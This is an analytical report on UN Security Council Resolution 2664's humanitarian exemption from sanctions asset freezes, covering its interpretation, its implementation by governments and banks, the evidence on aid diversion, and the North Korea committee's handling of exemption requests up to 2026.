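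"Basic human needs" is just as open to interpretation. The only guidance in the preamble is that these needs "differ depending on the specific context". One possible measure is the right to an adequate standard of living in human rights law. *Resolution 2664 (2022) and Counterterrorism Measures*, a Harvard Law School report (Lewis, Kapoor and Modirzadeh, 2024), lists food, water, hygiene supplies, clothing, shelter, medical care, sanitation and maternity care among the things this right can cover. Few governments would dispute any of these.

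It is less clear whether schooling, legal help and paid work count as basic needs. Human rights treaties protect all three, and people often depend on these things to meet their other needs. For example, a refugee without identity papers may not be able to register for food, so a lawyer who replaces the papers is arguably supporting a basic need. But if every recognised human right counted as a basic need, the word "basic" would exclude almost nothing.

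The Libya committee avoided defining humanitarian assistance. Its guidance says the term includes the activities in the UN's appeals for Libya but is not limited to them. Charities can therefore be sure that a project in an appeal qualifies. Each government decides what else qualifies when it writes the exemption into its own law, so a school project outside the appeals could be clearly lawful in one country and doubtful in another.

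### Paragraph 2: two years for ISIL and Al-Qaida

The asset freeze on ISIL and Al-Qaida applies to its targets worldwide, not just in one country. China, France, India, Kenya and Russia had concerns about exempting aid from it, according to the Global Observatory's *An Indefinite Humanitarian Carve-out for the ISIL/al-Qaida UN Sanctions Regime* (2024). As a compromise, paragraph 2 of the resolution applied the exemption to this freeze for only two years, until December 2024.

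The Council promised to decide on an extension before then, but this part of the exemption would have lapsed if it had failed to agree. Any permanent member could therefore have ended it by vetoing an extension, as it could have ended the Somalia exemption until 2020.

Global Sanctions states that the sanctions committee could have extended the exemption, but paragraph 2 leaves that decision to the Council. This matters because a single elected member could have blocked an extension in the committee. The Council continued the exemption in December 2024, with no end date.

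### Paragraph 3: "reasonable efforts"

Paragraph 3 asks organisations that rely on the exemption to make "reasonable efforts to minimize the accrual of any benefits prohibited by sanctions" to designated parties. This includes strengthening their risk management and due diligence, which means checking whom they deal with and where their money goes.

Paragraph 3 does not tell organisations to prevent all such benefits, or to take every possible measure against them. It is also not binding, because the Council "requests" compliance with it, whereas it "decides" the exemption in paragraph 1. That exemption does not depend on compliance with paragraph 3, so a charity with poor records probably keeps its protection under the resolution, though it could still lose its bank or its donors.

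Taken literally, the wording is also a little circular. If paragraph 1 permits a payment, sanctions no longer prohibit the resulting benefit, so there is nothing left to minimise. The drafters presumably meant benefits that the freeze would prohibit without the exemption.

Debarre (2024), in *Safeguarding Humanitarian Action from the Unintended Effects of Sanctions*, distinguishes the diversion of aid from incidental benefits, which come from ordinary, predictable operating costs such as taxes and electricity bills. An organisation should try to prevent all diversion, but it can usually only keep incidental benefits low, because it cannot, for example, run a hospital without paying for power.

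In examples from the United Nations report, organisations have refused to hire designated companies when others were available, and to pay exorbitant "visa entry taxes" for foreign staff. They have often stopped new demands for payment at checkpoints by talking with armed groups. These efforts require contact with people under sanctions, which some governments forbid. A ban on contact may therefore increase the benefits to sanctioned groups that it is meant to prevent, because a charity that cannot negotiate a payment has to pay whatever the group asks or turn back.

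Resolution 2761, which continued the ISIL and Al-Qaida exemption in 2024, calls for reasonable efforts to "eliminate or in any event minimize" the benefits. According to the Global Observatory article, this means that organisations must keep investing in risk management and share what they learn. The practical change looks small, because an organisation that cannot eliminate a benefit can still comply by minimising it, as before.

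### Paragraph 4: older resolutions and future freezes

Paragraph 4 gives paragraph 1 precedence over earlier resolutions where they conflict. The Libya sanctions, for example, already had a procedure for giving certain listed bodies access to money for humanitarian needs. The committee's guidance says that the new exemption overrides this procedure where the two conflict.

Paragraph 4 leaves the Afghan exemption of 2021 "in effect", and readers disagree about whether Resolution 2664 also applies to the Taliban sanctions. The text fits better with the view that both exemptions apply, because paragraph 1 covers all the Council's asset freezes and paragraph 4 does not exclude any of them. The United Nations report, however, treats the Taliban sanctions as the one set to which the resolution does not apply. The disagreement could matter for work outside Afghanistan, which the 2021 exemption does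 not cover, such as a clinic for Afghan refugees in Pakistan that has to pay someone on the Taliban list.

A larger dispute is whether Resolution 2664's exemption also applies to counter-terrorism rules that are not sanctions. Resolution 1373 of 2001 requires every state to stop people from making funds available to those who commit terrorist acts, whether or not the UN has listed them. Resolution 2462 of 2019 requires states to make it a serious crime to fund terrorists knowingly, "for any purpose". A charity that pays a road toll to a terrorist group could fall under both rules even if Resolution 2664 lifts the asset freeze. Lewis and colleagues regard the question as unsettled and leave it to states to decide.

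The argument that it does rests on two phrases. Paragraph 4 overrides "previous resolutions" without limiting this to resolutions on sanctions. Paragraph 1 says that the payments "are permitted and are not a violation of the asset freezes". The words "are permitted" would add nothing unless they also barred states from obstructing the payments on other grounds.

The narrower reading of paragraph 1, that it covers only asset freezes, is more convincing. If "are permitted" overrode every earlier resolution, it would also override the trade bans on North Korea, and a charity could ship pumps there without seeking approval. But in paragraph 7 the Security Council asks the Secretary-General to consider further standing exemptions from other kinds of sanctions, which would be pointless if paragraph 1 had already lifted those sanctions for aid. In the preamble, the Council also recalls Resolution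 2462 without amending it, and only urges states to consider how their measures against terrorist financing affect aid. A national court may therefore treat a charity's payment as a crime under a law based on one UN resolution even though another resolution permits it.

The rest of paragraph 4 applies the exemption to every future asset freeze that the Council imposes or renews, unless the Council explicitly decides otherwise. A government that wants a new freeze without the exemption must persuade the Council to say so.

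Resolution 2664's exemption probably applies to the UN sanctions on Iran that returned in 2025, though a cautious bank may want more certainty. Six resolutions on Iran came back into force on 27 September 2025 "in the same manner" as before July 2015, according to AKP's *UN confirms reactivation of sanctions on Iran* (2025). There was no general exemption for aid before 2015, so one could argue that the freeze returned without one. But the procedure that revived the sanctions comes from a 2015 resolution, and Resolution 2664 overrides earlier resolutions that conflict with it. The phrase "in the same manner" also does not look like an explicit decision to leave out an exemption that did not yet exist.

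### Paragraphs 5 and 6: briefings and guidance

The UN's Emergency Relief Coordinator, who heads OCHA, briefs the sanctions committees once a year, and organisations do not report each payment to them. The briefing covers the aid delivered under the exemption, diversion, safeguards, any obstacles to the work and any available information on payments to designated parties. Organisations should answer the Coordinator's questions within 60 days, and a committee can ask a government for more information about the organisations under that government's jurisdiction.

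These briefings have the same weakness as the earlier reports on Somalia, since much of their information comes from the organisations that use the exemption. Those organisations have a reason to be careful about what they write, because a charity that reports a payment to an armed group creates a record of something its own country may treat as a crime. ICVA's *United Nations Security Council Resolution 2664* (2025), a guide to the reporting process from a network of aid organisations, discusses the risks for charities.

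Paragraph 6 directs the committees to monitor how the exemption works, including any risk of diversion, and to issue guidance for governments. According to Debarre, six had issued guidance by November 2024: those for North Korea, Libya, al-Shabaab, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the Central African Republic and South Sudan. The ISIL and Al-Qaida committee, whose freeze worried governments most, published its guidance, the United Nations' *Implementation Assistance Notice* (2024), on 24 December 2024. The original two-year period had ended by then, so banks had no official explanation from this committee throughout it.

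The exemption applies even where a committee has issued no guidance, so a single member cannot suspend it by refusing to agree on any. But guidance can still help a bank compliance officer who is unsure whether a designated person may benefit from a payment. The officer can find a direct answer in the Libya notice, whereas paragraph 1 requires some interpretation.

### Paragraph 7: trade bans, arms embargoes and travel bans

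The exemption in Resolution 2664 lifts only the asset freeze. Although paragraph 1 mentions "goods and services", it does not allow aid organisations to send goods that other sanctions prohibit. If a charity sends a water pump to North Korea through a designated shipping agent, the resolution can cover its dealings with the agent, but the trade ban still applies to the pump.

The table gives an example for each type of sanction. Those for arms embargoes, travel bans and banking come from the United Nations report.

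| Type of sanction | Example from aid work | Does Resolution 2664 permit it? |
|---|---|---|
| Asset freeze | Paying an electricity bill to a ministry under a designated person | Yes, if the organisation and the work qualify |
| Trade ban | Sending a water pump to North Korea | No. The committee decides case by case |
| Arms embargo | Importing explosives and detonators to destroy landmines | No. The mine-clearing organisation needs a separate exemption |
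| Travel ban | Taking a wounded, designated fighter to the nearest hospital across a border | No. In emergencies, committees generally accept notification afterwards |
| Banking restrictions | Opening an account between a North Korean bank and a foreign one | No. The committee decides case by case |

Some of these sanctions have standing exemptions of their own. Arms embargoes commonly let the UN, journalists and aid workers bring in helmets and flak jackets for their own use, although the committee sometimes requires notice. Even so, some donors have hesitated to fund training in the laws of war because they thought training people who carry weapons would breach an arms embargo.

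Paragraph 7 asked the Secretary-General to report within nine months on the unintended harm from UN sanctions, including travel bans and arms embargoes. The report was also to recommend ways to reduce that harm, including "additional standing exemptions".

The report was published on time, on 8 September 2023, and clearly described several of these problems, including the permits that organisations needed for hygiene kits in North Korea. But its recommendations are modest. It recommends that governments write the exemption into national law and encourage donors and banks to adopt sensible risk policies. It adds that the Council and its committees could invite reports on obstacles and promote a consistent interpretation. It does not propose a standing exemption from any trade ban, arms embargo or travel ban, and says only that the Council "may need" to adjust the design and scope of the existing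 exemption.

One reason may be that the evidence was thin. The report says it is difficult to separate the effects of UN sanctions from those of national sanctions and other causes. But that difficulty is much smaller for the North Korean permits, because the UN committee requires them. The Secretary-General could have proposed a standing exemption for hygiene kits without working out how much of the country's poverty UN sanctions had caused.

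### A port fee in Libya

Suppose a charity ships flour and medicines to a Libyan port, where the port authority charges $4,000 to unload them. The Libya committee has designated the authority's director but not the authority itself.

The charity may not need the exemption at all. A freeze also forbids payments that benefit a designated person indirectly, so the fee is a problem if the director controls the authority's money. If the director is only a salaried manager, it may not be. A foreign charity will struggle to find out which is true, and the exemption saves it from having to. It can check the following points instead:

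1. **The type of sanction.** The obstacle is an asset freeze, and flour and medicines are not under a UN trade ban in Libya.
2. **The conduct.** The fee is a payment of funds, and the charity's bank is processing it. Paragraph 1 covers both.
3. **The purpose.** Flour and medicines are humanitarian assistance on any reading.
4. **Necessity.** The authority will not unload the ship without the fee. If there is another port nearby whose managers are not on any list, the strict reading might require the charity to use it. On the looser reading, the charity can take account of the extra distance, cost and danger.
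5. **The organisation.** The charity has a grant from its government and takes part in the UN's response plan for Libya, so it is on the list.

The UN freeze therefore permits the payment even if the director benefits from it, and the charity doesn't have to write to the committee. To meet the request in paragraph 3, the charity should check that $4,000 is the normal rate, pay into the authority's official account and keep the receipt. If the authority asks for $12,000 because the customer is a foreign charity, the extra $8,000 is much harder to justify as necessary. If the Emergency Relief Coordinator later asks about the payment, the charity has 60 days to answer.

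If the ship, the cargo and the fee were the same, but all of the charity's money came from private donors and it had no UN or other covered partner, the exemption would not apply, because the charity would not be on the list. Its bank would not be protected either, since paragraph 1 protects a bank only when a listed organisation delivers the aid.

The charity could ask the Libya committee to add it to the list, but every member would have to agree. It would probably do better to find a UN agency willing to take it on as an implementing partner for this shipment. The exemption would then cover the charity while it acted as the agency's partner, so it could pay the same fee to the same port authority.

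## What the standing exemption changed for aid work, 2023 to 2026

After Resolution 2664, aid organisations reported fewer delayed payments and more willing suppliers and donors. The gains were uneven, banks soon became more cautious again, and national sanctions still stopped some projects. By late 2024, no government or UN body had reported that the exemption led to diversion, and the Council had removed the exemption's time limit for the asset freeze on ISIL and Al-Qaida.

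### How governments wrote the exemption into law

A bank in New York answers to American regulators, so a UN exemption is of little use to it until American law contains the same permission. The United States acted first, when the Treasury issued a set of general licences on 20 December 2022, eleven days after the Council's vote. These are standing permissions under American sanctions law, and they cover the work of charities, the official business of certain international organisations, and trade in food, medicine and medical devices. According to Debarre, they apply to most American sanctions programmes, including many that have no UN counterpart. The Treasury also published guidance and reportedly set up a hotline for banks and charities (The Global Observatory, *One Year On*, 2023).

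The European Union added humanitarian exemptions in stages. In February 2023 it amended the regulations that implement UN sanctions, and later that year it added exemptions to ten of its own sanctions regimes. In February 2024 it added one to its counter-terrorism list, at first for only twelve months. By November 2024, 34 of its 41 sanctions regimes had an exemption, and 31 of these used the exact words of Resolution 2664. The identical wording helps a bank that works under several regimes, because its lawyers need to interpret the text only once.

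Britain also exempted aid from its UN-based sanctions in February 2023, but by late 2024 it had exempted aid from only some of the sanctions it imposes independently. Canada added an exemption to its counter-terrorism law. The West African bloc ECOWAS included one when it imposed sanctions on Niger after the coup of July 2023.

Elsewhere it is hard to tell what happened, because many countries, especially poorer ones, have no national law for carrying out UN sanctions, and so no text to amend or for outsiders to check. A charity there can show its bank the UN resolution, but the bank may not know whether a local court would accept it. Even in the United States, implementation was unfinished in late 2023, according to participants in a discussion summarised in the International Peace Institute's *Safeguarding Humanitarian Action in UN Sanctions and Counterterrorism Regimes* (2023).

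The new practice influenced how Washington imposed sanctions. In January 2024 it announced sanctions on the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen, but delayed them for 30 days to put exemptions in place and explain them to banks and shippers.

### What improved

Most of the evidence comes from the International Peace Institute, a think tank in New York. Its 2023 paper summarises a closed meeting of aid organisations, governments and UN officials, none of whom it names. Debarre's 2024 study draws on further meetings and on interviews, and argues for extending the exemption. The Irish government, which had helped to draft the resolution, paid for the study's publication. Neither paper followed a fixed group of organisations from before the resolution to after it, so they are better evidence of how the exemption helped than of how often it did.

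The best-known figure comes from the Norwegian Refugee Council, a large aid organisation, which reported that banks investigated 40% fewer of its payments in the months after the resolution. The 2023 paper reports a 44% fall at an unnamed organisation, compared with the same period a year earlier. This may well be the same organisation, so the second figure should not count as independent confirmation of the first.

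The improvement didn't last. By November 2023 the Norwegian Refugee Council was reporting a 300% spike in "de-risking", where banks avoid a type of customer instead of managing the risk. If both figures refer to the same investigations, and a 300% rise means four times as many, then every 100 investigations before the resolution fell to 60 and later rose to 240. The two figures may measure different things, but a manager who had planned on the 40% fall would have been badly unprepared for the spike. Debarre attributes it to the "external environment" and to some correspondent banks, which pass payments between other banks. The war in Gaza, which had begun the month before, may be part of the explanation.

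Individual cases are more persuasive, because they show the exemption doing some work:

- In Yemen, one organisation got blocked payments released quickly by explaining the exemption to the bank's head of compliance.
- In Libya and north-west Syria, money-transfer companies that had turned aid organisations away began to accept them.
- In the Sahel, an organisation signed a funding agreement that it said would have been unthinkable without an exemption.
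- In the Democratic Republic of the Congo, donors became readier to pay for work in areas held by M23, a rebel group under UN sanctions.

A wider choice of suppliers also lowers costs, because the only haulier in a city willing to work for a charity can charge what it likes. An organisation in Yemen found it easier to sign contracts for medicines and to hire transporters.

Some of the successes that supporters cite came from the earlier exemption for Afghanistan. The Red Cross's programme for 33 Afghan hospitals, for example, relied on the resolution of December 2021. The programme is good evidence for standing exemptions in general, but it does not show what Resolution 2664 added.

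The gain in legal certainty is easier to establish, because it follows from the resolution's text. In north-west Syria and Yemen, aid organisations have to pay their staff's income tax and social security to authorities run by listed groups. Those payments no longer breach the UN asset freeze if the organisation is of a type the resolution covers. Staff can also discuss the payments more openly than before, when the attitude was "don't ask, don't tell", according to one participant in the 2023 meeting.

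Accounts from Somalia differ on how quickly an exemption works. In his September 2023 report on the effects of sanctions on aid, the Secretary-General wrote that after the Council exempted aid there in 2010, talks between governments, banks and charities took only days to release payments that had been stuck for weeks. Yet one organisation told the International Peace Institute in 2024 that the Somali exemption had only recently changed behaviour as intended. Both accounts can be right, because a bank may take years to rewrite its rules and retrain its staff even if one official can release a payment in an afternoon. The Secretary-General thought it too early to judge Resolution 2664 after nine months.

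### What did not improve

Banks can lawfully refuse a customer, and the exemption did not make charities' small transfers more profitable. Banks must also follow anti-money-laundering rules, which contain no exemption for aid. In March 2023, the Norwegian Refugee Council found that companies dealing with Afghanistan were still refusing lawful business, more than a year after the UN Security Council had exempted aid there.

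Debarre suggests that governments could give banks letters promising not to prosecute them for particular transactions, or help pay for the channels that aid organisations use. Either would reduce the legal risk or the expense that a bank weighs when deciding whether to handle a transaction. More webinars on the resolution would help only banks that have misunderstood it.

Some donors stopped requiring charities to check the people they help against sanctions lists, a check that many charities refuse to do on principle. But other organisations reported that their donors demanded more compliance reports than before. Those donors feared that the exemption itself would increase diversion of aid, so they wrote into grant contracts some of the checks that the Council had left out. These demands are hardest on small local organisations, which may have one accountant to fill in different forms for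 several donors.

National laws were the biggest obstacle. In February 2023 an earthquake struck Turkey and north-west Syria, much of which was under Hayat Tahrir al-Sham (HTS), a group on the ISIL and Al-Qaida list. The UN exemption, adopted two months earlier, covered payments to HTS for aid work, including taxes in Idlib. But American criminal law forbids "material support" to terrorist organisations, and the Treasury's licences don't change that law. The Global Observatory reports that organisations cut back projects in the area because of this law. American and EU export restrictions, which had no standing exemption for materials needed to rebuild infrastructure, also kept some of them out, such as parts for pumping stations.

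Russia made a similar complaint in December 2024, when its representative, Evstigneeva, told the Council that national sanctions led contractors, transport companies and insurers to refuse aid work that the UN allowed (UN Security Council, record of the meeting). Russia was under heavy Western sanctions itself and had an interest in making this complaint, but the Syrian cases support it.

### The evidence on diversion

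The statements about diversion in the table are more qualified than the claim, often made by supporters of the exemption, that nobody has found any. Those from OCHA, the UN's humanitarian office, come from the United Nations' *Security Council Sanctions Committee concerning South Sudan Receives Briefing* (2024). The last is from the Monitoring Team, the experts who assist the ISIL and Al-Qaida committee, and appears in the UN Security Council's *Letter dated 21 July 2025 from the Chair of the Security Council* (2025).

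| Date | Who | Statement |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | A participant in the International Peace Institute's meeting | No evidence of "systemic" diversion |
| November 2024 | OCHA, on South Sudan | No reports received, but listed people may have benefited indirectly |
| November 2024 | Debarre | "No reported evidence" of diversion, or of a significant increase in incidental benefits |
| December 2024 | The United States | "No concrete evidence of significant aid diversion" |
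| July 2025 | The Monitoring Team | Governments "did not report any information" about diversion |

OCHA referred to "existing incidents of aid diversion" in South Sudan, but it had received no report that people on the sanctions list took the aid or were known to have gained from it. According to the United Nations, OCHA gave the Sudan committee the same assurance with the same caveat.

Debarre's definitions also exclude ordinary taxes and fees, which is reasonable because the Council meant to allow them. Debarre notes too that the exemption does not protect sham charities. That is legally correct, but it means that money a terrorist group raised through a fake charity would not count as abuse of the exemption, even though India had warned of exactly this in 2022. India was presumably worried that the exemption would make it easier for a fake charity to persuade a bank or a donor, and a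 count of abuses by genuine organisations cannot show whether it did.

### How anyone would have noticed

Reports of diversion could reach the Council in two main ways. Aid organisations could tell OCHA, which briefs the committees every year, or governments could tell the Monitoring Team.

The first channel looks weak, since charities can incriminate themselves by using it. In its briefing on Somalia, OCHA said it had received no reports of payments to listed people or for their benefit, or of any diversion (the United Nations' *Security Council Al-Shabaab Sanctions Committee Briefed by OCHA, UNODC*). That is hard to believe of Somalia, where Al-Shabaab raises at least $100 million a year, mostly through extortion and forced taxation. The Secretary-General's 2023 report named Somalia as a place where aid work can produce incidental benefits for listed groups despite every precaution. One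 organisation at the 2023 meeting was supporting clinics in areas where listed people operated or held territory. If OCHA heard of no payments, even the lawful ones that the exemption exists to permit, the most likely explanation is that organisations weren't reporting them.

The public also learns very little from these briefings. The United Nations' *Security Council Sanctions Committee concerning Sudan Receives Briefing* (2023), which covers the first Sudan briefing, records that OCHA spoke about the delivery of aid and that members thanked the speaker, but it contains no findings.

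The second channel depends on what governments choose to pass on. The Monitoring Team's July 2025 report, which rests on their contributions, says that they provided no information on human trafficking. Yet an earlier passage describes an ISIL recruiter who trafficked children from Burundi to rebel camps in the Congo. The lack of information from governments therefore did not mean that no trafficking had happened, or even that the team knew of none.

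The team's next report, published by the UN Security Council (2026), covers the second half of 2025. Its section on terrorist financing lists ransoms, gold mining, road tolls and transport fees among the income of JNIM, Al-Qaida's affiliate in the Sahel, and doesn't mention aid. Aid convoys also use those roads, but the report doesn't break down the tolls by payer.

The investigators who looked into missing food aid in Somalia in 2010 interviewed people involved in the deliveries and traced who owned the transport companies, though their estimate was shaky. Neither OCHA's briefings nor the Monitoring Team's reports describe a similar investigation for Resolution 2664.

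The claim that incidental benefits have not increased significantly also lacks a baseline, because under "don't ask, don't tell" hardly anyone had recorded what they were in 2022.

The lack of reported cases is still some evidence against large-scale abuse. Several governments had doubted the exemption from the start, and some of them have capable intelligence services. Before December 2024 Russia had a strong reason to produce a case of abuse, because it was arguing for another time limit. Evstigneeva spoke of abuse by non-profit organisations in general but did not name one that had misused the exemption. A large scheme involving a well-known charity would probably have become public. Small, scattered losses, such as a few sacks taken at a checkpoint or a contractor paying off a local commander, would probably have gone unreported with or without the exemption.

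The exemption also allows for some benefit to listed groups. Harvard Law School PILAC's *Interpretive Note on Resolution 2664* (2023) points out that the Council rejected a "zero-tolerance" approach. In 2024 the Council needed to know whether the benefit to listed groups had grown larger than the value of the aid, but it had almost no figures on that benefit.

### Resolution 2761: the end of the trial

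The exemption from the ISIL and Al-Qaida asset freeze, the part of Resolution 2664 with the widest reach, was a two-year trial due to end on 9 December 2024. The sanctions list then held over 260 people and almost 90 organisations in some 30 countries, where about 100 million people depended on aid.

The United States and Switzerland circulated a draft on 21 November that extended the exemption with no end date. Security Council Report's *Vote on a Draft Resolution Extending the Application of Resolution 2664* (2024) describes the negotiations. Most members agreed with the draft, but Russia wanted another two-year term, stronger monitoring, and passages on diversion and on national sanctions. The drafters added some wording from the 2022 resolution and set a deadline of 2 December for objections. Russia objected. The drafters then revised the text again and set a new deadline of 5 December,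 and no member objected.

Russia got several changes of wording, but no time limit or text on national sanctions. The resolution mentions reported cases in which ISIL and Al-Qaida used non-profit organisations as fronts, and contains the request to "eliminate" benefits to listed groups where possible. OCHA's briefings must also cover the effect on the people who receive aid. France obtained a line asking for regular briefings. The Council adopted Resolution 2761 unanimously on 6 December.

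The Global Observatory attributes the change in attitudes since 2022 to three developments during the trial: governments put the exemption into law, aid organisations documented its benefits, and nobody produced evidence of diversion. This reasonably explains why China and France, which both had doubts in 2022, were content. But India and Kenya, which also had doubts, had left the Council by then, so some of the unanimity came from the rotation of seats.

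The trial worked very well politically. It let doubtful governments accept the exemption in 2022 with the option of ending it in 2024. By then, ending it would have meant taking away a permission that charities and banks were already using.

The trial was a poor experiment because the Council had not said what result would count as failure and had no earlier figures for comparison. The time limit also affected the behaviour being tested. Debarre found that banks and enforcement agencies hesitated to make expensive changes for a rule that might expire, and one organisation's contract for a water project in Syria depended on the exemption staying in force. The benefits were therefore probably smaller than they would have been under a permanent exemption. There may also have been fewer abuses, since charities that knew the Council was watching had good reason to be careful.

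On 8 December 2024, two days after the vote, HTS and its allies took Damascus, and a group on the ISIL and Al-Qaida list was now leading the government of Syria. If the exemption had lapsed that week, an aid organisation could have breached the UN asset freeze by paying an ordinary tax or an electricity bill to the Syrian state.

The new situation in Syria also showed where the exemption stops. In the first half of 2025 some governments considered helping to pay Syrian state employees but were unsure whether this would breach the asset freeze. Resolution 2664 covers aid by the UN and other listed kinds of organisation, but not one government's direct support for another's payroll. The Monitoring Team asked the committee to clarify this. In November 2025 the Council took Syria's president, Ahmad al-Sharaa, and one other man off the list.

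### Other kinds of sanctions

The Secretary-General's September 2023 report proposed no new standing exemptions from travel bans, arms embargoes or other measures. It may have overstated how well the existing procedures worked. It described the North Korea committee as deciding within five days, or fewer in an emergency, but WHO waited 41 days for a decision the following spring.

The Council's response was correspondingly small. Resolution 2761, its main decision on the subject since then, again deals only with asset freezes. The sanctions committees did act on one of the Secretary-General's suggestions, to explain the exemption in official notices. Only the North Korea committee had issued a notice when the report came out, and five more committees had done so by November 2024. That left eight of the 14 sanctions regimes without one, including those for Yemen and Sudan, where some of the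 largest aid operations are. The ISIL and Al-Qaida committee issued its notice that December.

Exemptions from travel bans are still decided case by case, and even governments have trouble with the procedure. In the first half of 2025 the Monitoring Team counted 19 trips by al-Sharaa and a colleague, both still under a travel ban. Governments requested exemptions for only 13 of them, and nine of those requests arrived less than two days before the journey, although the committee asks for 15 working days' notice. The team recommended that the committee consider ways to strengthen the procedure. Unlike a head of state, a charity with a truckload of pumps at a border can't travel first and leave the paperwork to others.

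### Iran since September 2025

The UN asset freezes on Iran that returned in September 2025 are the first real test of the promise that Resolution 2664 would apply to future sanctions. The resolution probably covers them, since the Council made no explicit exception for Iran.

A probable exemption may not be enough for a bank. An official notice like the one for Libya would settle the matter, but a sanctions committee can issue one only by consensus. Russia and China deny that the sanctions on Iran validly returned, so they are unlikely to agree to a notice explaining how an exemption from them works.

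The answer also matters less for Iran than it would elsewhere. The restored UN measures include bans on arms and on nuclear and missile technology, which the exemption does not cover. Most banks that refuse to send money to Iran began refusing long before September 2025, because of American sanctions. A charity that wants to pay a clinic's suppliers in Tehran will usually have to satisfy the US Treasury's rules even if the Security Council permits the payment.

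## North Korea, 2023 to 2026: why requests were still held

On 2 June 2023 the 1718 Committee revised its guidance for aid organisations to take account of Resolution 2664. Most organisations no longer needed the committee's approval for payments that might reach a designated body, but they still needed it to send pumps, vehicles or steel pipes. The United States held requests to send these goods for most of 2025.

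### The revision of June 2023

The United Nations' *Security Council 1718 Sanctions Committee Approves Updates to Implementation Notice* (2023) summarises the change. An organisation on Resolution 2664's list does not need a case-by-case exemption from the asset freeze, but it does need one for anything prohibited by "any other measure" in the North Korea resolutions, "including but not limited to sectoral measures". The second phrase covers restrictions unrelated to goods, such as those on North Korean banks.

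The committee left the rest of the procedure much as it was in 2020, and it still set itself no deadline.

It also asked governments and aid organisations to send any information about the risk of diversion to the committee and its Panel of Experts. Russia's veto ended the Panel in April 2024, so the committee has no investigators of its own to check what happens to aid in North Korea. Eleven countries, including the United States and South Korea, then formed their own monitoring team. According to Security Council Report's *August 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026), the team has published two reports, one on military cooperation with Russia and one on cybercrime and IT workers.

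### A pump and a port fee

Suppose UNICEF sends a village a $350 water pump and pays a port company $200 to unload it. Some of that $200 reaches a designated body.

| | The fee | The pump |
|---|---|---|
| What stands in the way | The asset freeze | The trade ban on machinery |
| Committee's consent | Not needed | Needed |
| Can one member stop it? | No | Yes, with a hold or an objection |
| What UNICEF has to do | Make reasonable efforts to keep the benefit small | Send a full application and wait |

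In practice, the fee and the pump are harder to separate. Under the UN Security Council's guidance, the application for the pump should name every party to the transfer, including North Korean ones, and describe the payments involved, so all 15 members will learn about the fee. No member can forbid the fee, but one that dislikes it can place a hold on the application for the pump.

The standing exemption helps more when the cargo is rice, which the trade ban never covered. A UN agency can now ship the rice and pay the same fee without writing to the committee. Before December 2022, it might have needed an exemption just to pay the fee.

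### Which organisations qualify

UN agencies and Red Cross bodies can use the standing exemption in North Korea as they can anywhere else. Under Resolution 2664, a charity can use the exemption only if it has government funding and takes part in a UN plan, appeal or cluster.

Joining a UN plan or appeal is the harder test. The UN appealed for money for North Korea in 2018 and 2019, but North Korea has since shut out foreign aid staff, and there may be no current appeal for a charity to join. The resolution does not say the plan must cover the country where the charity makes the payment, so a large charity that takes part in the UN's plan for Sudan could argue that it qualifies in North Korea too. A bank might not accept this argument, and it would not help a small charity that works only in North Korea. That charity would need a UN agency or a Red Cross body to take it on as a partner.

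The 17 projects that the United States held in 2025 are a reasonable sample of who still tries to send aid. Asia Business Daily's *UN Grants Sanctions Exemptions for Some Projects on North Korea* breaks them down in the first two columns.

| Who ran the project | Projects | Can it use the standing exemption for payments? |
|---|---|---|
| International organisations, including WHO, UNICEF and FAO | 8 | Yes |
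| Gyeonggi Province, a regional government in South Korea | 3 | Not on the list |
| Private South Korean organisations | 2 | Only if they pass both tests or work as a partner |
| Organisations based in other countries, including the United States | 4 | Only if they pass both tests or work as a partner |

So as many as nine of the 17 may have needed the committee's consent even for a payment. The committee can add organisations to the list, but its 2023 guidance only repeated the resolution's wording.

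### From one week to nine months

The committee could act quickly when no member objected. Medical Aid for Children, a South Korean charity, asked on 4 April 2023 for more time to deliver medical equipment, and the committee replied on 11 April (UN Security Council, 2023). WHO's request to import oxygen concentrators also took a week, according to the dates in the committee's letter to the agency (UN Security Council, 2023). So did an extension for Christian Friends of Korea that December, according to another letter (UN Security Council, 2023). The no-objection procedure allows five working days, which is all that a week contains, so the chair must have circulated each request almost at once.

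The committee answered more slowly the next spring. UNICEF waited nine days for permission to import parts for its cold-storage equipment, according to the UN Security Council (2024). IGNIS Community, an American charity, waited 26 days for an answer about an extension, by the dates in a second UN Security Council (2024) letter, and WHO waited 41 days for an answer about its tents. New approvals were still being reported in January 2025, and NK News' *FAO and UNICEF win sanctions exemptions to deliver $163K in aid* describes two that ran until that December.

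The approvals then stopped. Security Council Report's *November 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025) states that since February the United States had "apparently" held every exemption request from a UN agency, which it had not done under President Biden. The hold must also have covered other applicants, because nine of the 17 projects did not belong to international organisations.

Most of the evidence about the American role comes from unnamed diplomats. The best on-the-record confirmation comes from Russia, which sits on the committee and would know. In June 2026 Alexander Alimov, a Russian deputy foreign minister, told RIA Novosti that "common sense" had prevailed in Washington and that the United States had lifted its suspension of 17 applications in February (*МИД приветствовал снятие блока США на ряд проектов по гумсодействию КНДР*, 2026). Russia's own hold on an American request to blacklist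 seven ships had apparently lasted until that same month.

The lack of a chair may slow the committee's paperwork, but it doesn't prevent approvals. The Council did not fill the post until May 2025. The post was vacant again at the start of February 2026, according to Security Council Report's *February 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026), yet the committee approved all 17 projects on 5 February. It still had no chair in August.

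The time limits on holds did not help the applicants much either. Even at the nine-month maximum, a hold on any request that arrived in February or March 2025 should have expired before the release. Either none of the 17 requests arrived that early, the United States turned some of its holds into objections, or the committee did not enforce the limit. The limit also probably does not explain the release, because 17 requests from so many organisations are unlikely to have reached their deadlines on the same day.

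### New projects or extensions

Asia Business Daily reported that all 17 projects had received exemptions before and were waiting for extensions. *UN Security Council to exempt sanctions on humanitarian aid for North Korea* (Kim, Reuters) reported that the approvals would allow "fresh humanitarian aid" into the country, which some readers took to mean new projects.

The approval letters would show whether the 17 exemptions were new or extensions, because a letter that extends an exemption gives the date of the original one. The 2024 letter to IGNIS, for example, refers to an exemption of August 2022. Without the February letters, extensions are more likely. "Fresh" aid can mean more aid, and the Reuters article is inaccurate elsewhere (it dates Resolution 1718 to North Korea's sixth nuclear test, when it followed the first). Most organisations would also have needed extensions rather than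 new exemptions by 2025. Medical Aid for Children was still asking for more time in 2023 under an exemption from August 2020. However, only one newspaper states outright that all 17 were extensions, and a few could have been new.

Whether these requests were extensions affects how one judges the hold. If they were, all 15 governments had already looked at the goods, the recipients and the monitoring plans and let them through. An applicant may change its list of goods when it asks for more time, which can leave something new to check. But reviewing the same milk machine or X-ray unit again should turn up very little, and it's hard to see how that could take nine months.

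### The policy review and the release

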